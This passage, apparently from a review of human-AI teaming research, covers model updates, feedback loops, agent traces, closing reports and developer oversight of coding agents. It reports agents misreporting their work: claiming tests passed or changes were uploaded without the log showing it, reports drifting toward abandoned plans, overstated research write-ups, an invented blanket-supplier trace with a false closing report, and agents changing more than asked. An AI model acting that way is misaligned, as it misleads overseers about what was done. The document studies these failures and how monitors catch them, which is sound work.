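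A model's behaviour may change even when its version name does not. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes the same test run on one dated version of GPT-4o in May and again in June. The effect under study was strong in May and absent from all eight runs in June. The paper infers that the model was updated without notice, which is plausible, but this is a single case and the supplier had not confirmed the change.

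### When a team's choices become training data

Models also change because of what their users do. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the feedback loop in recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos, products or driving routes. People's choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices are used to train it again.

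One of their examples is a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the records happen to show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. A program sends officers to the first district because its record is higher. The officers find crimes there, which raises the record further, so the program sends them back the next day. Nobody finds the crimes in the second district. Although every entry is true, the records come to show a large difference in crime that does not exist.

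Ensign and colleagues corrected the simulation by making the program less likely to send officers back to a district as it received reports from officers it had already sent there. In general, a learning system has to distinguish data that it collected because of its own decisions from data it would have collected anyway.

People's judgements can shift too. In experiments published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot trained an AI on human judgements that contained a slight bias, for instance towards seeing groups of faces as sad. The AI exaggerated the bias. New participants who repeatedly saw its answers became more biased, and the effect was stronger than when people exchanged judgements with other people.

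That human half of the loop could easily occur in a small team, since it needs only one person and one machine. The other half depends on how the machine learns. A rescue robot that retrains on its partner's choices could form a tight loop, because one person supplies all its data. If the person accepts its suggestion to search the north side first, the robot records more victims there and suggests it again. A language model that a supplier trains on data from millions of people will hardly respond to one team's habits, though the team may still adapt to the model.

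A small team can weaken such a loop by telling the robot the reason for a choice, such as a closed bridge. The team can also occasionally search the south side first to find out what it misses by usually starting elsewhere.

Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that follow the whole loop. They call for records of what the system recommended, how people responded and how the system was retrained at each step. Platforms seldom release such data. A small team could itself record what the robot recommended and how the person responded, which would show whether the person chose the north side independently or followed the robot's advice.

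### Mutual learning over years

In Gravity Spy, a long-running project, volunteers and a machine-learning program both sort images of glitches, the bursts of noise that disturb gravitational-wave detectors. The exchange between them is meant to help both. Newcomers start with images that are easy for the program to classify and move on to harder ones. Their classifications help train the program, and experienced volunteers can propose new kinds of glitch that it hasn't yet been trained to recognize.

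In *Mutual learning in human-AI interaction*, Østerlund, Crowston and colleagues (2024) analyse the project using the psychological concept of a *zone of proximal development*, the range of tasks a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The program helps volunteers by choosing images in that range, and the volunteers help the program keep up as the data change. Østerlund and colleagues take this as evidence that people and machines can support each other's learning, but also describe the difficulties of designing for it.

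A small team would find parts of this hard to copy. Gravity Spy has enough volunteers for several to classify the same image and outvote one person's mistake. It can also give a learner easy images for practice. A rescue team with one person and one robot has no second opinion, and it cannot control how difficult an earthquake rescue will be.

Few studies cover such long-running cases. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024. It divides a team's life into four phases: forming the team, working out tasks and roles, developing as a team, and improving over the long term. Most of the studies concern the two middle phases. Researchers therefore know much more about how people divide a task with a machine than about what happens when a new person joins or the team has worked together for a year.

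### What co-evolution requires

These cases suggest that a team needs five things to keep what its people and models have learned about each other as they change. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

| Requirement | In the rescue team | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A readable account of what changed on each side | The robot shows where its old and new routes differ; the person explains any new habits | Tested for the machine's side in a short game; only argued for the person's |
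| A way to test old expectations | The team repeats trips on which it used to trust the robot | Tested on models, but not as a routine for teams |
| Time to relearn | The person practises with the new version before a real mission | Researchers have observed relearning, but the value of set-aside time is only argued |
| A way back | The team can return to the earlier route planner | Partly tested |
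| People with enough skill to judge | The person plans some routes alone | Mostly argued |

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides the best test of explanations of how a model has changed. In its experiment, 280 people watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. They corrected its moves, and a program then proposed a new policy that fitted their corrections better but could still be worse overall. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the update.

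Some people saw both policies on the grid where they had given their corrections, while others saw them on the grid where the policies' scores differed most. When an update was harmful overall, 72.7% of decisions were correct among people shown the grid with the largest score difference, compared with 42.0% among those shown the familiar grid. Yet people who saw the familiar grid felt more strongly that the demonstration showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

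To find the most different grid, the program needed a scoring rule that matched what people wanted. If a supplier had such a rule for real work, it could often reject harmful updates without asking anyone. Without one, it could still show cases where the two versions act differently and let people judge which is better. That would be closer to most teams' situation, but also a harder test.

The machine also needs a record of changes in the people, or it will keep acting on a former partner's preferences. Written goals, including those in files that people share with AI agents, can go out of date in the same way. A short note of who prefers what, and why, would let a newcomer correct the robot, but none of these experiments tested one.

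Testing old expectations is mostly a matter of choosing the right cases. The team should draw them at random from those it accepts without checking, since new errors do most damage there. In the worked example, the new model fails on 12.5% of those cases. A sample of *n* cases will include at least one new error with probability

1 − 0.875ⁿ

The chance of finding at least one such error is about 74% with 10 cases and 93% with 20. But if new errors affected only 1% of trusted cases, a sample of 20 would reveal one 18% of the time, and the team would need about 300 cases to reach 95%. A small team can catch a badly incompatible update by itself but needs a supplier's larger tests to find rare new errors.

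How long relearning takes depends on how often the task comes up. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. After it gave several wrong answers with high confidence, they became worse at judging it, and they began to improve again only about 25 cases later. A radiologist might see 25 cases in a morning, but a rescue team might take years to see that many.

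People may be willing to relearn when they know a model is new. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analysed chat logs and found that people settle on a few ways of phrasing requests within three to five sessions. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing changed about as much as a beginner's does between early sessions. These people had chosen to try the new model, and the study did not measure whether they got better results.

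Mohanty and colleagues also let ten regular users of a photo-identification site switch between the old and new face-recognition models for two weeks. Across 100 photographs, the users preferred the new model for 54, the old one for 27 and both together for 19. One person used the old model to find a match that the new one had missed. The study shows that people use both versions, but with so few users and no comparison group, it doesn't show that access to both improves their results.

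In Solomon and colleagues' study, participants could refuse an update to their agent. Those who saw the most different grid ended up with better agents than people whose agents updated automatically. This comparison does not separate the benefit of refusing from the benefit of seeing the demonstration.

Returning to the old model also becomes less safe with time. In the worked example, a user who has fully adapted to the new model accepts 86 of its answers. The old model is wrong on 16 of those cases, so after a sudden return the user would miss 16 errors, more than after the original update. Teams should therefore keep the old model available mainly during the first weeks, and treat a later return as another update that people have to learn.

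The last requirement is the easiest to overlook because Bansal and colleagues took it for granted in their experiment, where workers who distrusted Marvin could press a button that always gave the right answer. At work, people must rely on their own skill instead, and that skill may fade. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation deprives people of the practice they need to take over when necessary.

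There is some evidence of this from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop.

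Skill also affects the other four requirements. Someone who can no longer plan a route cannot tell whether the robot's new routes are better, and may accept a harmful update even after seeing a clear comparison. Regular practice without the machine is a remedy, but it takes time and gives up the machine's help on those cases. People probably need different amounts of practice for a skill they use every day and one they need only when the machine fails.

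## Experiments and analyses on the records that AI agents leave

Someone who has kept the skill to judge a machine's work also needs evidence. When an AI agent has worked alone, that evidence is usually its trace, the record of its plans, actions, tool use and stated reasons. Researchers have studied whether people can find errors by reading traces, and whether an agent's account of its work matches what it did.

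### What a trace contains

Suppose the coordinator of a rescue team asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier that can deliver 40 blankets by Friday. A shortened, invented trace might look like this:

| Part of the trace | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan | Compare three suppliers on price, delivery charge and delivery date |
| Action | Open supplier A's page: $480, delivery $30, arrives Thursday |
| Action | Open supplier B's page: $440 |
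| Action | Search for B's delivery charge: nothing found |
| Stated reason | B probably charges the same as A, so use $30 |
| Action | Open supplier C's page: page does not load |
| Closing report | Compared three suppliers. B is cheapest at $470 with delivery and can deliver by Friday. |

The agent compared only two suppliers, guessed B's delivery charge and never checked B's delivery date. Its stated reason shows that it guessed the charge, but the coordinator has to notice that an action is missing to discover the problem with the date.

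The software that runs an agent records its actions automatically, but the agent writes the plan, the reasons and the closing report. A reader can therefore check what the agent wrote against the log of actions, provided the log is readable. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a program that records the action, the state before and after it, the output and the time for each step of a coding agent's work. It distinguishes 12 kinds of action, from reading a file to asking the user's permission. Traces of agents that use a web browser often include screenshots too.

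### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents.

In the first study, people could watch the agent, change its plan and take over the browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none got the right answer. In another task, the trace listed three items as added to an online order, and one person believed it although the cart contained only two.

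People found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible step, such as "find the youth price", without showing how the agent carried it out.

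The specification also took the longest to review, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for each of the others. Each summary had its own set of tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

The third study was a fairer comparison. Twelve new people each judged eight finished runs, half of which had wrong answers. They had the ordinary trace for four runs, and for the other four they also had requirements, assumptions and highlights, all linked to the relevant steps. The table gives the effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

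| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | *g* | 95% range for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The accuracy figures amount to 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The gain in speed is larger, but its range includes zero, and it covers only the cases where people found the error.

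The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people rated their confidence at 5.1 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.7 and 4.8, so doubt no longer helped people spot wrong answers.

The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand, following the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a green tick. In the blanket example, "delivers by Friday" would have a tick beside it. The interface made the agent's statements easier to find and read but did not check whether they were true. People could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

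### Programmers and silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a visible defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told all the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

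The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Carelessness doesn't explain most of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. The researchers traced what happened next:

| Stage reached | Cases, of 71 |
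|---|---|
| Did an extra check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

The largest loss came at the second stage. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but a programmer has to think of that test. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it. Even when a programmer appears to verify the code by asking the agent to check it, the programmer may still not know which risks the agent examined.

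Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The benefit of programming skill makes it more worrying if that skill fades when a machine takes over the work.

### Confidence, pauses and gaze

If a computer could tell when someone had stopped checking properly, it could prompt them to look again. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded typing, eye movements, heart activity and breathing to see which of these were associated with success.

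| Sign | Silent defect fixed | Silent defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, out of 5 (first and second rounds) | 4.3 and 4.2 | 4.1 and 3.9 |
| Self-rated thoroughness, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of the time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

Programmers were highly confident whether they fixed a defect or missed it. Their thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only when the researchers compared each person's ratings with one another, since someone who gave high ratings on every task was not necessarily more careful than anyone else. The sixteen programmers who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed.

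Pauses in typing are the most interesting sign because the programmer might be reading the code or thinking of a test. A program that measured involvement by counting keystrokes would miss that work. But pauses and long task times may also result from finding a defect, since the programmer needs extra time to fix it and may stop typing while the agent makes the repair. The averages cover whole tasks, so they don't show whether the pauses came before the programmer found the defect.

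Among the 16 programmers who fixed one defect and missed the other, the difference in eye fixations reversed, with slightly more fixations on the task they got right. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure. These results don't rule out a more precise signal around the moment of discovery, but an employer who monitored staff with these sensors today would learn little about the quality of their checking.

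### After a visible failure

Failures seemed to make the programmers more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the 11 cases come from only six people.

Fading alertness doesn't fully explain the drop to 9%. Programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if the effect of a failure simply wore off, the rate should return to about 39%. Perhaps one success after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at first, or these six were weaker programmers. The 9% is also uncertain because it represents only one fix among 11 defects, and one more would double it. Elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 40% for all 35 silent defects that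 followed a visible failure, which means 14 fixes, but the two groups add up to 13.

Feedback on results may have a more lasting effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed programmers how their solutions had done. The programmers fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. In the second round, more of their checks exposed the defect and they recognised it more often, although they did not check more often. Practice could also explain the improvement, because everyone had received feedback before the second round.

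### When a visual layout helps

VibeTrace, which displays a run as a chain of icons with failed actions in red, had a much better result than the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Yan and colleagues gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, half with this layout and half with the coding program's usual text log. People answered 95% of the questions correctly with the layout and 76% with the log, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100.

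These people had an easier job because each excerpt covered only part of a session, and each question directed their attention to one thing, such as where an error occurred or what caused it. They did not have to decide whether a finished piece of work was right, or suspect a problem that no question mentioned. The result shows that a good layout helps people understand a trace and locate an error once they have a reason to look for one.

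One of the expert users in a later part of the study had such a reason. He had asked an agent to compare two designs and write up the result as a web page. Three red icons led him to discover that the agent had no permission to use the file-writing tool. But a red icon appears only when an action fails, and many harmful actions succeed. In the blanket example, no red icon would appear when the agent guessed the delivery charge.

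Laying out an agent's steps visually can also reveal missing ones. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu and colleagues had 20 people judge whether an agent had completed office tasks. Participants saw a progress list and the output, and in some sessions they could also open a graph of the agent's steps. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. In one task, the user's prompt had swapped the destinations of two groups of articles, and 5 of 6 people noticed with the graph, compared with 1 of 6 without it. The graph helped little when an agent treated a fictional town in a job applicant's CV as a place in Europe (3 of 6 people noticed with it and 2 of 6 without it), because the step itself looked normal.

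How people used the graph also mattered. They judged correctly in only one of the ten sessions in which they looked at the output alone, and in neither of the two in which they looked at the graph alone. When they compared sources, such as the prompt and the output, they were right in 17 of 23 sessions. The people who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with, so telling everyone to do so might not work equally well.

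Every run in this study contained an error, so someone who rejected every run would have got a perfect score. The study therefore cannot show whether the graph helps people tell good runs from bad ones or only makes them more critical.

### Common errors and small groups

As in the simulator experiments, errors were much more common in these studies than they would be with a reliable agent, so people may have been more alert than they would be at work.

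Detection could also be better at work than in these studies, because people know their own projects and have to live with the consequences. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve much effort.

A detection rate also depends on which defects the researchers choose. Programmers fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, so a different selection could have made the overall figure of 39% much higher or lower. The planted defects were also small and self-contained, unlike a mistaken assumption that spreads through a large project. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used real runs instead of planting errors, but the runs came from GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Newer agents probably make fewer of those mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to spot.

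With only 12 people in the study, moderate effects are hard to tell from chance. If the new interface raised accuracy from 73% to 77%, an experiment would need roughly 1,700 independent judgements with each interface to detect the difference reliably, and this study had 48. Its finding is best read as "no large improvement in accuracy", which is still useful evidence against the idea that a better summary would solve the problem.

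### How closely a closing report matches the log

People under time pressure may read only the agent's final report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with the logs in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions, recorded while developers worked on their own projects and containing 355,942 agent actions. A language model extracted steps and claims from the agents' plans and reports, and the researchers matched the claims to actions.

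On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. The researchers then gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the listed types were correct with how many of the actual types were listed.

Both figures mainly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions and score at most 0.13. Developers don't want a report that mentions every file the agent opened, and a report could leave out 90% of the actions and still contain everything they need.

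The errors in individual reports are stronger evidence of a problem. In some reports, the agent claimed that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, or that it had uploaded its changes when the log contained no upload. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that unsupported claims often described a result without the action that would produce it. The claim about the supplier's Friday delivery in the blanket example is of this kind.

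It isn't clear how common such claims are. The researchers used simple rules to check claims against the log, and had a language model judge those the rules could not settle. In total, 35% of all claims were classed as unsupported. A human coder then checked 99 of the model's verdicts and accepted only 36% of the claims, while the model had accepted 67%. Their agreement was little better than chance (κ = 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers report this failure and draw no conclusion from the 35%.

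### Do reports drift back to the plan?

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether an agent that abandons its plan later writes as though it had followed it. They reduced plans, logs and reports to sequences of action types and compared them with two measures:

divergence = 1 − (planned steps that occur in the log in the planned order ÷ planned steps)

repair = share of the report's steps that match the plan in order − share that match the log in order

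Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. Two of the three planned steps occur, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. If the agent reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both reported steps match the plan but only one matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

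Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Median repair was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports move closer to the plan when agents depart from it.

Some of this correlation is built into the measures. When an agent follows its plan exactly, the log contains the whole plan in order, so any part of the report that matches the plan must also match the log, and repair cannot be positive. As divergence grows, higher repair values become possible, whatever the agent writes. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't remove this effect. A better test would measure the correlation when each plan and its log are paired with a report from an unrelated session. Until someone does this, the drift is plausible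 but its size is unknown.

Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards in sessions where the agent had strayed far from its plan, so departing from a plan was not in itself a sign of bad work. An agent that finds a better approach while reading the code should abandon its first plan, and the developer needs to know that it did.

### Choices the agent made without telling the user

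A report can be accurate and still omit the one decision the user would have questioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find such decisions for the user. It has three sets of 100 cases, all from software engineering.

In the first set, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitoring model has to identify behaviour in the code that the remaining text doesn't specify. In the second, they changed what the code does in five places per project while keeping the existing tests passing. The third uses real sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. The model is given only the part of the session before the objection.

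Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with the original material and then with a program that groups related evidence and links it to its source. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| What the model has to do | Range of scores, original material | Range of scores, grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify behaviour the documentation leaves open | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Explain how the code departs from the documentation | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
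| Find evidence of the decision the user later questioned | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

Even the best models thus failed to find any of the key evidence in about 40% of the real sessions. Three of the models found some of it in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions, but only 42% of the longest third. Grouping the evidence raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points. It helped less with understanding, since the best score for identifying the questioned decision stayed at about 0.5.

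Users' objections are a good way to find decisions that mattered to someone, but the third set leaves out any choice that users didn't notice. To compensate, the second set includes changes the researchers made on purpose, which may be easier or harder to find than an agent's own. The scores are for models working alone, so they don't show whether a person who received these findings would make better decisions.

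The researchers then added the review method to a coding agent and tried it on five research tasks adapted from known problems. In one, a new method scored higher than the old one after being given a larger search budget. In another, the agent's test of an online service had used stored responses and never contacted the service. The agent disclosed these problems only with the added review. These demonstrations used selected cases and don't show how often the review would raise needless alarms.

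Closing reports on research are hard to check because often nobody knows the right answer in advance. Epoch AI, a research group, asked leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covers a single research problem, but Epoch AI could compare each write-up with a known result, which most readers cannot do. A manager with only the write-up would have to rerun the experiments or inspect the log to find the exaggeration.

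### Designing a trace that people can check

These studies support listing a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions separately from its actions. In the blanket example, the list would show "B's delivery charge: assumed" and "delivery by Friday: not checked". Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues relied heavily on the requirements, and some wanted to change assumptions they disagreed with. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. The rise in misplaced confidence suggests that a tick should appear only when something other than the agent's own statement supports it, though nobody has yet tested this. A language model could add the ticks, but somebody would first have to check its verdicts against a person's, because the model in the coding study was lenient.

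Each claim in a closing report should also link to its evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that results and actions need different links. "Edited the file" can link to the edit, but "all tests pass" has to link to a test run that passed, and an interface could mark the claim if there was no such run. Links save people from searching through a long log, but people still have to interpret what they find. In five of Dissanayake and colleagues' cases, programmers had output in front of them that revealed the defect, but did not recognise it. Stating the expected result next to the actual one ("should be 0, is 50") would make a defect harder to overlook.

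The third consequence is that prompts for people to look more closely belong where an inspection is likely to be worth the effort, since nobody can examine every step of every run. The review that Sun and colleagues added to the coding agent happens at three sensible moments: when the plan leaves an important choice open, when the agent changes its approach, and when it draws a conclusion. The results after visible failures suggest adding a check after several successes in a row, though the evidence comes from very few people.

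The content of the prompt probably matters as much as its timing. Most of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were already checking, so a general reminder to be careful would have added little. A more useful prompt would name a requirement that no test covers, such as refunds. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this kind of support but did not test it. A confidence rating would be a poor way to decide who needs it.

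A readable trace can also help people teach an agent. In VibeTrace, a person can return to an earlier step, correct the agent there and keep the work that came before. One user did this when an agent chose colours for a website without asking. The program turned his correction into a written rule to agree on the visual design before building, and the agent followed it in a later project. The rule's history shows which correction it came from, so the user can check what the agent learned and why.

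The measured benefit is small so far. On 20 programming tasks, each attempted five times, agents with such rules solved 68% and agents without them solved 65%, at about 15% lower cost. The feedback in that test came from an automatic checker that determined whether each solution worked. A person who corrects an agent can be wrong, and the program would then store the mistake as a rule unless its language-model filter or a later reader caught it.

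## Field studies and interviews in teams that work with AI agents

Researchers have studied teams that work with AI agents by interviewing people, sitting in on working sessions and reading the files that teams share with their agents. People in these teams decide whether to open a record at all, and what they need to know may exist only in a colleague's memory. In tests of traces, by contrast, researchers choose the record, ask someone to check it and usually know where the error is. Most of the teams studied develop software or do research, and many participants work for companies that build AI agents.

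### One question, three answers

In 2026, Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied two teams and their own working environment. One of the teams analyses large biological datasets, and its members are rarely in the same place. The researchers interviewed four members, observed five working sessions and read some of the team's conversations with an AI assistant.

The team kept its slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in Common Context, a store shared by people and agents. Before an agent wrote analysis code, it asked the team about the planned analysis one question at a time, in a *question loop*. Members often gathered round the screen to debate the answers. The loop produced a specification, a text file with the study's research questions, terms, constraints and decisions, and the agent then worked from it.

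When an agent asked three team members the same question, each gave a different answer. Such a question might be whether to drop samples with missing values. If the agent had chosen without asking, the three could have interpreted the same result under different assumptions. Most transparency designs show people the agent's reasoning, but when an agent asks questions, people have to explain their own reasoning to each other and to the agent.

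One person typed while the others talked, so many of the reasons the team worked out in these sessions never reached the specification. Common Context did not highlight changes, people did not always check it for updates, and agents did not reliably bring up earlier work when it became relevant. These problems affected handoffs most. Checking an agent's analysis could take several specialists, but they often received code that showed what the agent had done but not why.

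### Plans that go out of date between meetings

The second team, seven people in machine-learning research, coordinated through quarterly objectives, two-week work periods and weekly meetings. Members described times when everyone believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas about the priorities or what would count as success. Since nobody openly disagreed, the differences often went unnoticed until the next meeting. The team's slides recorded its decisions but rarely the alternatives it had rejected. People who missed a meeting asked a colleague what had happened, and those conversations left no record.

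Members said agents widened the gap by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison team without agents, and teams misunderstood their objectives long before AI.

In the third case, the researchers studied themselves. From March to October 2026 they worked in the Assembly, a shared repository of goals, specifications, agent instructions and meeting records. Agents consulted the goals and specifications first. The researchers kept developing their ideas in meetings and while editing documents, but often left the goal files unchanged. An agent could therefore follow a written goal exactly and still produce something the team no longer wanted.

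The newer thinking was often in the repository too, somewhere in 186 meeting transcripts. The researchers had trouble telling which of this material an agent was using, and the repository did not include their own conversations with agents. According to shared mental model theory, teammates need compatible knowledge, but in the Assembly people and agents could read the same file and differ over whether it still applied.

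Writing more down may not help. Lindley and colleagues cite a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which context files written for agents raised the cost of running the agents and did not generally improve their success.

### Build, act, drift, rebuild

Lindley and colleagues describe the pattern in all three cases as a cycle. People and agents *build* enough common ground to start, then *act* on it, which changes the situation. Their interpretations *drift* apart, and they have to *rebuild* enough agreement for the next step. The stages can overlap. Drift does damage when people expect incompatible things of each other, but some drift is harmless or even useful. For example, a statistician and a biologist may disagree about how convincing a result is and still agree on the next experiment.

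A team needs to know the status of its files as well as their contents. A goal may be current or historical, and some members may accept it while others oppose it. The researchers describe a goal file and a plan for a meeting with an engineering partner. Both were current when an agent prepared the slides, and both became historical soon after the meeting. If someone later asked the agent to prepare a similar meeting, nothing in the files would show that they were old.

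Since nobody can recheck every file before every action, the researchers suggest rechecking at *consequential moments*, when an action depends on something whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Examples include handoffs and returning to a project after time away. This is consistent with the rule for when an inspection is worth the effort, since an old file raises the chance of an error and an irreversible action raises the loss.

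This framework is untested. The researchers developed it from the three cases, so the cases cannot also confirm it. One case is their own team, and they used AI to help analyse the other two. For a fair test, researchers could ask some teams to confirm the status of their goals before each handoff, then compare how much work those teams redo with how much other teams redo when they carry on as usual.

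### How developers oversee coding agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of individual oversight. It draws on interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent, divided the work into small pieces and sometimes wrote the most important lines of code themselves.

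The developers rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it ran. When they did notice a problem, intervening did not always work. One developer found that an agent seldom recovered after taking a wrong approach, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Most of the remaining effort went into reviewing the finished code. One developer approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration. Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code, and each time the agent fixed something they had to check everything again in case it had changed other parts. They used four shortcuts:

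| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests leave out a requirement |
| Skim the code and the agent's summary for anything odd | The error looks plausible |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | The developer cannot recognise a mistake |

The first two fail in practice. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found agents departing from their plans, and Dissanayake and colleagues found programmers missing defects that the supplied tests did not catch. The last is the hardest to avoid. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that it looked right. Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement offers little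 protection if both tend to make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Reading everything would use up much of the time the agent saves. But the developers, interviewed in July and August 2025, gave their agents small, quick tasks, which the researchers think is why watching the agents seemed unnecessary. Agents now often work much longer on a single request.

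*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, more than in the interviews a year earlier. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Practice may have changed as tasks grew longer. The difference may also come from how the question was asked, since someone who glances at the screen now and then could say yes to the survey but tell an interviewer that they rarely monitor the agent.

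### Permission to act

Coding agents often stop to ask permission before they run a command, change a file or use the internet. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

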